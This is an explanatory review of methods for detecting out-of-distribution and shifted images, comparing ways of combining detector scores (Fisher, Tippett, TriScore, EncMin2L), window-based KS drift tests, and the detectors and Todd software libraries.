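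Choosing detectors well helps most on the hardest images. On SSB-Hard, the best group of four reached 79.7%, about four points above the full pool. On SSB-Easy, the best four reached 92.0%, one point above it. The two groups share no detectors. MSP, GradNorm, ReAct and RMD were best on the hard set, and DICE, MaxCos, KL-Matching and ViM were best on the easy one. (KL-Matching compares the classifier's probabilities with the typical probabilities for each class.) These scores are also somewhat inflated, because the team picked each winner from 1,001 possible groups of four using the same images that produced its score.

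In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods*, Novello, Prudent and colleagues (2024) started from 28 scores. They observed that combining more than four brought no improvement and sometimes lowered the AUROC, so they searched only among groups of up to four. This seems at first to contradict the advice to use a large pool.

Piantanida and colleagues used examples of the shift to choose which scores to combine. They split each collection of unfamiliar images in half, chose the combination on one half and tested it on the other. On a 200-class version of ImageNet with near classes, the best single score reached 83.8% and the best combinations reached 88.3%. On CIFAR-10 with near classes, combining scores gained at most 0.4 points, and some of the chosen combinations did slightly worse than the best single score. As in the 2024 subset study, the best combination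 changed from one test to the next.

The two teams measured different things. The 2024 study found that a larger pool is safer if the user cannot tell good groups from bad ones. Novello and colleagues looked for the best group when the user has data to identify it, and found that a few complementary scores are then enough. The hindsight result of 91.4% is consistent with their finding. The full pool scored 1.6 points lower, which is roughly what a user loses on this benchmark by not knowing which detectors suit the images to come.

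How the scores are combined probably matters too. Novello and colleagues used four methods, none of which adds up p-values. Two of them estimate the share of ordinary images that look no more suspicious than the new one on every score, and flag the new image if that share is high. This joint share can never exceed the lowest share for any single score. If three scores place an image above 99% of ordinary images but a fourth places it above only 30%, the joint share is at most 30% and the image passes as ordinary. Each added score is another chance for this to happen, whereas in Fisher's sum one unremarkable p-value cannot cancel several very small ones. This cannot be the whole explanation, because their other methods include a majority vote, which does not have this problem.

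Novello and colleagues also tried choosing groups without examples of the real shift, using outside image collections that didn't overlap with the test data as a stand-in. Many of these groups offered a better balance between near and far classes than any single detector. However, each search returned between 9 and 18 candidate groups, so the user would still have to pick one. The approach also depends on the stand-in images resembling the real shift.

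### A newer test of combining

Gursoy and Mansard tested their detector, TriScore, on four ImageNet classifiers. TriScore combines three signals: an energy score, a measure of how close the classifier is to changing its answer, and a measure of how much the prediction changes when the image is flipped or cropped. For each image, it gives most weight to the signal furthest outside its normal range.

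On ordinary images of unknown classes, TriScore averaged 82.7% AUROC. Seven of the 15 single detectors did better, the best being CADRef at 87.1%. A plain average of the same three signals scored 82.9%, so TriScore's more elaborate weighting did not help here, much as Fisher's method improved little on a plain average in 2024. According to Gursoy and Mansard, TriScore did only moderately well because, unlike CADRef and ViM, it does not use detailed feature statistics of the training data.

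TriScore's strength is on images altered to fool the classifier, where the weighting raised the average from 61.9% to 65.8%, higher than any single detector's average. To test whether the gain came from their three signals or from combining signals in general, Gursoy and Mansard also merged existing detectors in groups of three. They tried three ways of merging each group and reported the best. GEN, which appears in several groups, is an entropy score computed from the classifier's probabilities.

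| AUROC on altered images, % | Mean of four networks | Worst network | Best member alone, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEN + KNN + MSP | 66.8 | 61.1 | 63.3 (GEN) |
| TriScore | 65.8 | 62.1 | – |
| GEN + GradNorm + MSP | 63.2 | 59.1 | 63.3 (GEN) |
| GEN + ViM + GradNorm | 62.6 | 57.5 | 63.3 (GEN) |
| Energy + GradNorm + KNN | 60.8 | 58.0 | 61.0 (Energy) |

The first group's results support the main idea of the 2024 paper. KNN and MSP are both weaker than GEN on these images, yet adding them raised the mean by 3.5 points, above TriScore's. TriScore still had a slightly better result on its worst network. The group beat TriScore only when Gursoy and Mansard merged the detectors by rank. Merging by rank, like using p-values, discards the original scale of each score.

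None of the other three groups did better than its best member. All three contain GradNorm, which averaged 50.1% on the altered images, no better than chance. In the 2024 study, GradNorm was in the best group of four on ordinary unknown classes. Whether a detector adds useful information or noise therefore depends on the shift, and a group of three has few other detectors to offset a useless one. Gursoy and Mansard did not test Fisher's method or a group as large as 14, so it is unknown how well the full combination would work on such images.

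Computing time and memory also limit how many detectors a user can run. In a timing test on the small CIFAR-10 images, KNN took 380 seconds, TriScore 65 and MSP 26. KNN has to search the stored features of the whole training set, which for ImageNet means 1.28 million vectors and between 3.9 and 15.5 gigabytes of memory, depending on the network. The pool of 14 includes KNN, so running the full pool requires this time and memory in addition to what the other 13 detectors need.

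## Results on batches and streams, and the released software

Anyone monitoring a deployed classifier needs to know whether the incoming data as a whole have changed, which a single strange image does little to show. Dadalto and colleagues therefore ran two more experiments. In the first, they tested separate windows of images for a shift, and in the second, they followed a continuous stream as its images got steadily worse.

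### How the window test works

The reference window holds the scores of 1,000 clean validation images. Write Fᵣ(t) for the share of reference scores at or below t, and Fₘ(t) for the same share in a new window of m images. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is then

KS = maxₜ |Fₘ(t) − Fᵣ(t)|.

A window of three images might have scores at the 2nd, 5th and 10th percentiles of the reference. All of the window but only 10% of the reference lies at or below the third score, so the gap there is 0.90. If the scores were at the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles, the largest gap would be 0.20. The test raises an alarm when the largest gap exceeds a threshold.

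Unlike the test for single images, this one is two-sided. Scores at the 90th, 95th and 98th percentiles also give a gap of 0.90, so three images that look unusually normal are as likely to be flagged as three that look unusually odd. That suits a test for any change, but if shifts nearly always lower the scores, it is somewhat less sensitive than a one-sided test would be.

The KS statistic depends only on the order of the scores, which Brown's correction does not change, so the correction has no effect on these results. Dadalto and colleagues suggest that knowing the distribution of the combined score would allow a more powerful test that compares the window directly with the theoretical curve. They did not run this test, so the window experiments do not show whether the curve is accurate.

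Small windows can reveal only large shifts. If a share β of the data comes from the shifted distribution, the true gap between the curves is at most β, however good the detector. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the usual threshold is about 1.36 × √(1/m + 1/r), where m is the number of images in the window and r is the number in the reference. With 64 images and a reference of 1,000, the threshold is about 0.175, so a shift that affects one image in ten will usually go unnoticed. Even with a perfect detector, the window would need about 226 images to lower the threshold to 0.1.

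### New classes and new styles in small windows

The team built clean windows from ImageNet images and shifted windows by mixing in other images. For semantic shift they used OpenImage-O, a varied set of web images from unknown classes that also appeared in the single-image tests. For covariate shift they used ImageNet-R, which shows 200 ImageNet classes in forms such as cartoons, paintings and origami. They varied the share of shifted images from 0 to 1 and the window size from 1 to 1,000.

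The main numerical results are for ResNet-50 and fully shifted windows of three images. AUROC is now the probability that a random shifted window has a larger KS gap than a random clean one. Figures after ± are the reported spreads.

| AUROC, % | ImageNet-R (new styles) | OpenImage-O (new classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher | 94.3 ± 0.2 | 95.7 ± 0.4 |
| Stouffer | 92.8 ± 0.2 | 95.5 ± 0.4 |
| Average of the p-values | 92.5 ± 0.2 | 95.3 ± 0.3 |
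| MaxCos | 92.2 ± 0.3 | 95.5 ± 0.4 |
| ViM | 92.2 ± 0.5 | 95.4 ± 0.4 |
| MSP | 83.6 ± 0.5 | 89.0 ± 0.4 |
| Smallest p-value (Tippett) | 82.0 ± 1.0 | 81.5 ± 0.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 71.2 ± 1.8 | 77.6 ± 1.8 |
| GradNorm | 49.7 ± 1.0 | 67.4 ± 1.2 |

On new classes, Fisher's method and MaxCos are effectively tied, since their 0.2-point difference is smaller than the spread of either. On new styles, Fisher's method leads the best single detectors by 2.1 points, well outside the spread. Those detectors, tied at 92.2%, are MaxCos, ViM, ReAct and ODIN, which divides the logits by a large constant before turning them into probabilities.

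The choice of combination rule matters more here than on single images. Averaging the p-values gives 92.5% on ImageNet-R, barely more than the best single detectors. Fisher's logarithm adds 1.8 points to that, compared with only half a point on single images.

As before, the larger benefit of combining detectors is protection against choosing a bad one. A detector picked at random from the 14 would average 84.9% on ImageNet-R and 89.5% on OpenImage-O. GradNorm was in the best group of four on single images of unknown classes, but it is no better than chance on ImageNet-R. Anyone who chose that group using the single-image benchmark would have included a detector that contributes nothing on drawings and cartoons.

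These differences shrink quickly as windows grow. With eight images per window, Fisher's method perfectly separated fully shifted OpenImage-O windows from clean ones, and the team reports similar behaviour for all the detectors. The choice of detector therefore matters mainly when the window is very small or only part of it has shifted. Larger ResNets did slightly better on new classes and about the same on new styles. The team also plotted results for the ViT-L-16 transformer, but the table covers only ResNet-50, where Fisher's method had been the strongest on single images.

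ImageNet-R is clearly a harmful shift, though the paper probably overstates the harm. The paper reports that ResNet-50's accuracy on these images is 1.33% when all 1,000 classes are possible predictions, and 36.2% when predictions are limited to the 200 classes that occur. For ViT-L-16 the figures are 1.67% and 64.3%. Removing 800 wrong answers is unlikely to raise accuracy that much, and a mismatch in class numbering could produce figures near 1%. The higher figures are more believable, and they are still far below the two networks' accuracies on ordinary photographs, 76.1% and 85.8%.

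In the experiment, the team knew which windows it had altered, but a user in the field has to choose the windows without knowing where the data has shifted. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) argues that a detector can report drift because of how the user cuts the data into windows, even when the process behind the data has not changed. For example, if a street camera's reference data covers day and night, a one-hour window at midnight looks shifted and a 24-hour window does not, although the street follows the same routine every day. The paper also argues that users can rarely verify drift in practice, which makes it hard to know whether an alarm was right.

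### A stream that gets steadily worse

The stream experiment tested whether the detector scores correlate with the classifier's accuracy, which a real user could not measure without labels. The team used 19 kinds of corruption from ImageNet-C, such as noise, changed brightness, pixelation and compression. Each stream began with clean images, followed by corrupted images at five levels of increasing severity. A window of 64 images moved along the stream one image at a time. At each step, the team computed the average detector score and the classifier's accuracy on the images in the window. They then measured the correlation between the two series.

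On ResNet-50, Fisher's method reached an average correlation of 0.96, the same as Doctor and MSP. Igeood reached 0.95, KNN and RMD 0.92, GradNorm 0.91 and Mahalanobis 0.81. Combining the detectors therefore did no better than using MSP alone, the simplest detector in the pool. Dadalto and colleagues reply that MSP and Doctor do poorly on their other benchmarks. The window results support them, since MSP is more than ten points behind Fisher's method on ImageNet-R.

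A correlation of 0.96 is less impressive than it sounds, because accuracy and most scores both fall as the corruption gets stronger. If accuracy dropped by ten points at each severity level, the level number alone would correlate perfectly with accuracy (with the sign reversed), even though it contains no information about the images. GradNorm's correlation of 0.91 suggests that the test is easy, since the same detector could not distinguish ImageNet-R windows from clean ones.

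The result still matters because it is the paper's only direct evidence on whether the scores can distinguish harmful shift from harmless shift. No other experiment relates the scores to lost accuracy.

But the team computed a separate correlation for each corruption and then averaged the 19 results. Correlation ignores the scale of the scores, so the same average score could correspond to 70% accuracy under a change of brightness and 40% under noise without lowering any of the 19 correlations. In that case, a user who didn't know which corruption was present couldn't set one alarm threshold for both. A more demanding test would mix the corruptions, include some that don't reduce accuracy, and check whether one threshold identifies the harmful ones.

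### When the smallest p-value is enough

Tippett's rule keeps only the smallest p-value. It did badly on the windows, at 82.0% for new styles and 81.5% for new classes, but a newer method, EncMin2L, relies on it to cover both kinds of shift. Bhuyan (2026) introduced EncMin2L in May in *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models*.

EncMin2L uses three encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. They are CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text, DINOv2, which was trained on images without labels, and a ResNet-50. For each encoder, Bhuyan trained two diffusion models, one on the raw numbers and one on a normalized version. Each model estimates how probable an image's numbers are among ordinary images, and the estimate is converted to a p-value using a reference set. EncMin2L takes the smaller p-value for each encoder and rescales it, because the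 smaller of two independent uniform p-values averages 1/3 instead of 1/2. It then keeps the smallest of the three results.

Bhuyan tested it with the small CIFAR-10 photographs as the in-distribution data. The unfamiliar images were street-view house numbers (SVHN), photographs of other classes of objects (CIFAR-100) and corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs. The table shows whichever of the two versions suits each encoder better.

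| AUROC, % | House numbers | Other classes | Corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 97.7 | 84.1 | 90.7 |
| DINOv2 | 86.8 | 96.4 | 56.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.2 | 77.0 | 98.1 |
| EncMin2L | 95.1 | 94.2 | 96.3 |

Each encoder was the best on one kind of shift and clearly weaker on at least one other. EncMin2L came within three points of the best encoder in every case. Removing the encoder that specializes in a shift lowered the result on that shift by 11 to 13 points, while removing either of the others left it unchanged or raised it by up to 1.2 points. The gap to the best encoder was larger with CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, where EncMin2L reached 80.6% on house numbers and CLIP alone reached 90.3%.

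Bhuyan chose Tippett's rule over Fisher's because Tippett's is stronger when only one test responds, while Fisher's is stronger when several respond together. Calculations for three independent tests confirm this.

| p-values | Combined by Fisher | Combined by Tippett |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.038 | 0.015 |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.006 | 0.143 |

Bhuyan also proves that the smallest p-value falls below any threshold at least as often as each separate p-value does. This result is less useful than it sounds, because ordinary images also fall below the threshold more often. To keep false alarms at 5% with three independent tests, the user must lower the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017. With 14 tests, the threshold would be about 0.0037, and only three or four images in a reference set of 1,000 score that low. Tippett's rule is therefore better suited to a few tests than to a large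 pool.

Weak correlation between the encoders is part of the explanation, but it does not favour Tippett's rule by itself, because the more separate evidence it provides also helps Fisher's method. On ordinary images, the correlations between Bhuyan's encoders run from 0.17 to 0.39, against about 0.92 between two versions of the same encoder. The stronger reason for taking the minimum p-value, as Tippett's rule does, is that only one encoder may respond well to a given shift. DINOv2 learned to ignore corruption, so its p-values for corrupted photographs are mostly noise, which Fisher's method would add to the sum. The 14 detectors of Dadalto and colleagues suit Fisher's method because they all use one classifier and many respond to the same image.

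The two studies also conflict less than the window results suggest. Bhuyan tested only single images, and on single images Tippett's rule was 1.3 points behind Fisher's in the 2024 paper. The large gap appears only on windows. On single OpenImage-O images, Tippett's rule scored 91.7% and ReAct 90.4%. With windows of three, ReAct rose to 94.5% while Tippett's rule fell to 81.5%. This fall is odd because three images hold more evidence than one, and 13 of the 14 individual detectors did improve. Since the KS statistic uses only the order of the scores, a rule that orders single images well should also do well on windows.

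Dadalto and colleagues do not explain the drop. They may have applied the rule differently to windows, for example by computing one p-value per detector for the whole window and merging those. Until someone reproduces the result, it is weak evidence against Tippett's rule. Bhuyan's comparison does not include Fisher's method, so it cannot show which rule is better for separate encoders. Running both rules on the same three encoders would show which works better.

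### The detectors library and Todd

The 2024 paper links to the repository of detectors, a Python library that Dadalto released in May 2023. The library's page on PyPI, the main index of Python packages, lists more than 20 detection methods, automatic dataset downloads and ready-made benchmarks. The library works only with models written in PyTorch, a common machine-learning framework, and its benchmarks and datasets cover only images.

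To add a detector, a user writes a function that takes a batch of images and a classifier and returns one score per image. A one-line label, register_detector, names the function, and the user can then run it on the same benchmarks as the built-in methods. If the detector, like Mahalanobis, must first learn from reference data, the user instead writes a class with an extra fitting step.

The documentation of the Detectors package includes all 14 detectors from the paper, but not the method that combines them. It also omits Fisher's method, Stouffer's method and Brown's correction. The package's aggregation functions, which include the mean, minimum, maximum and median, are mainly for merging one detector's scores across a network's layers. Its benchmarks cover unknown classes and gradual corruption, but none runs the KS test on windows. To reproduce the paper, a user has to write the missing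 steps, which take a few lines because they amount to ranking scores and adding logarithms.

Development of the library appears to have stopped. Version 0.1.11, from around January 2024, was still the newest in May 2026. In October 2025, the library had 12 stars on GitHub and one other package depended on it, according to *detectors*, a page of package statistics on Ecosyste.ms.

Dadalto had also released Todd, a counterpart for text, in February 2023, with a companion package, ToddBenchmark. The group's research on text combines scores in another way. In *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection*, Darrin, Staerman and colleagues, including Dadalto and Piantanida, take the scores from different layers of one language model. They found that the last layer, the usual choice, is rarely the best for text, and that the best layer varies with the task. They therefore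 merge the scores from all layers, without using examples of OOD text. For images, they found that the last layer is usually best, so merging layers helps less.
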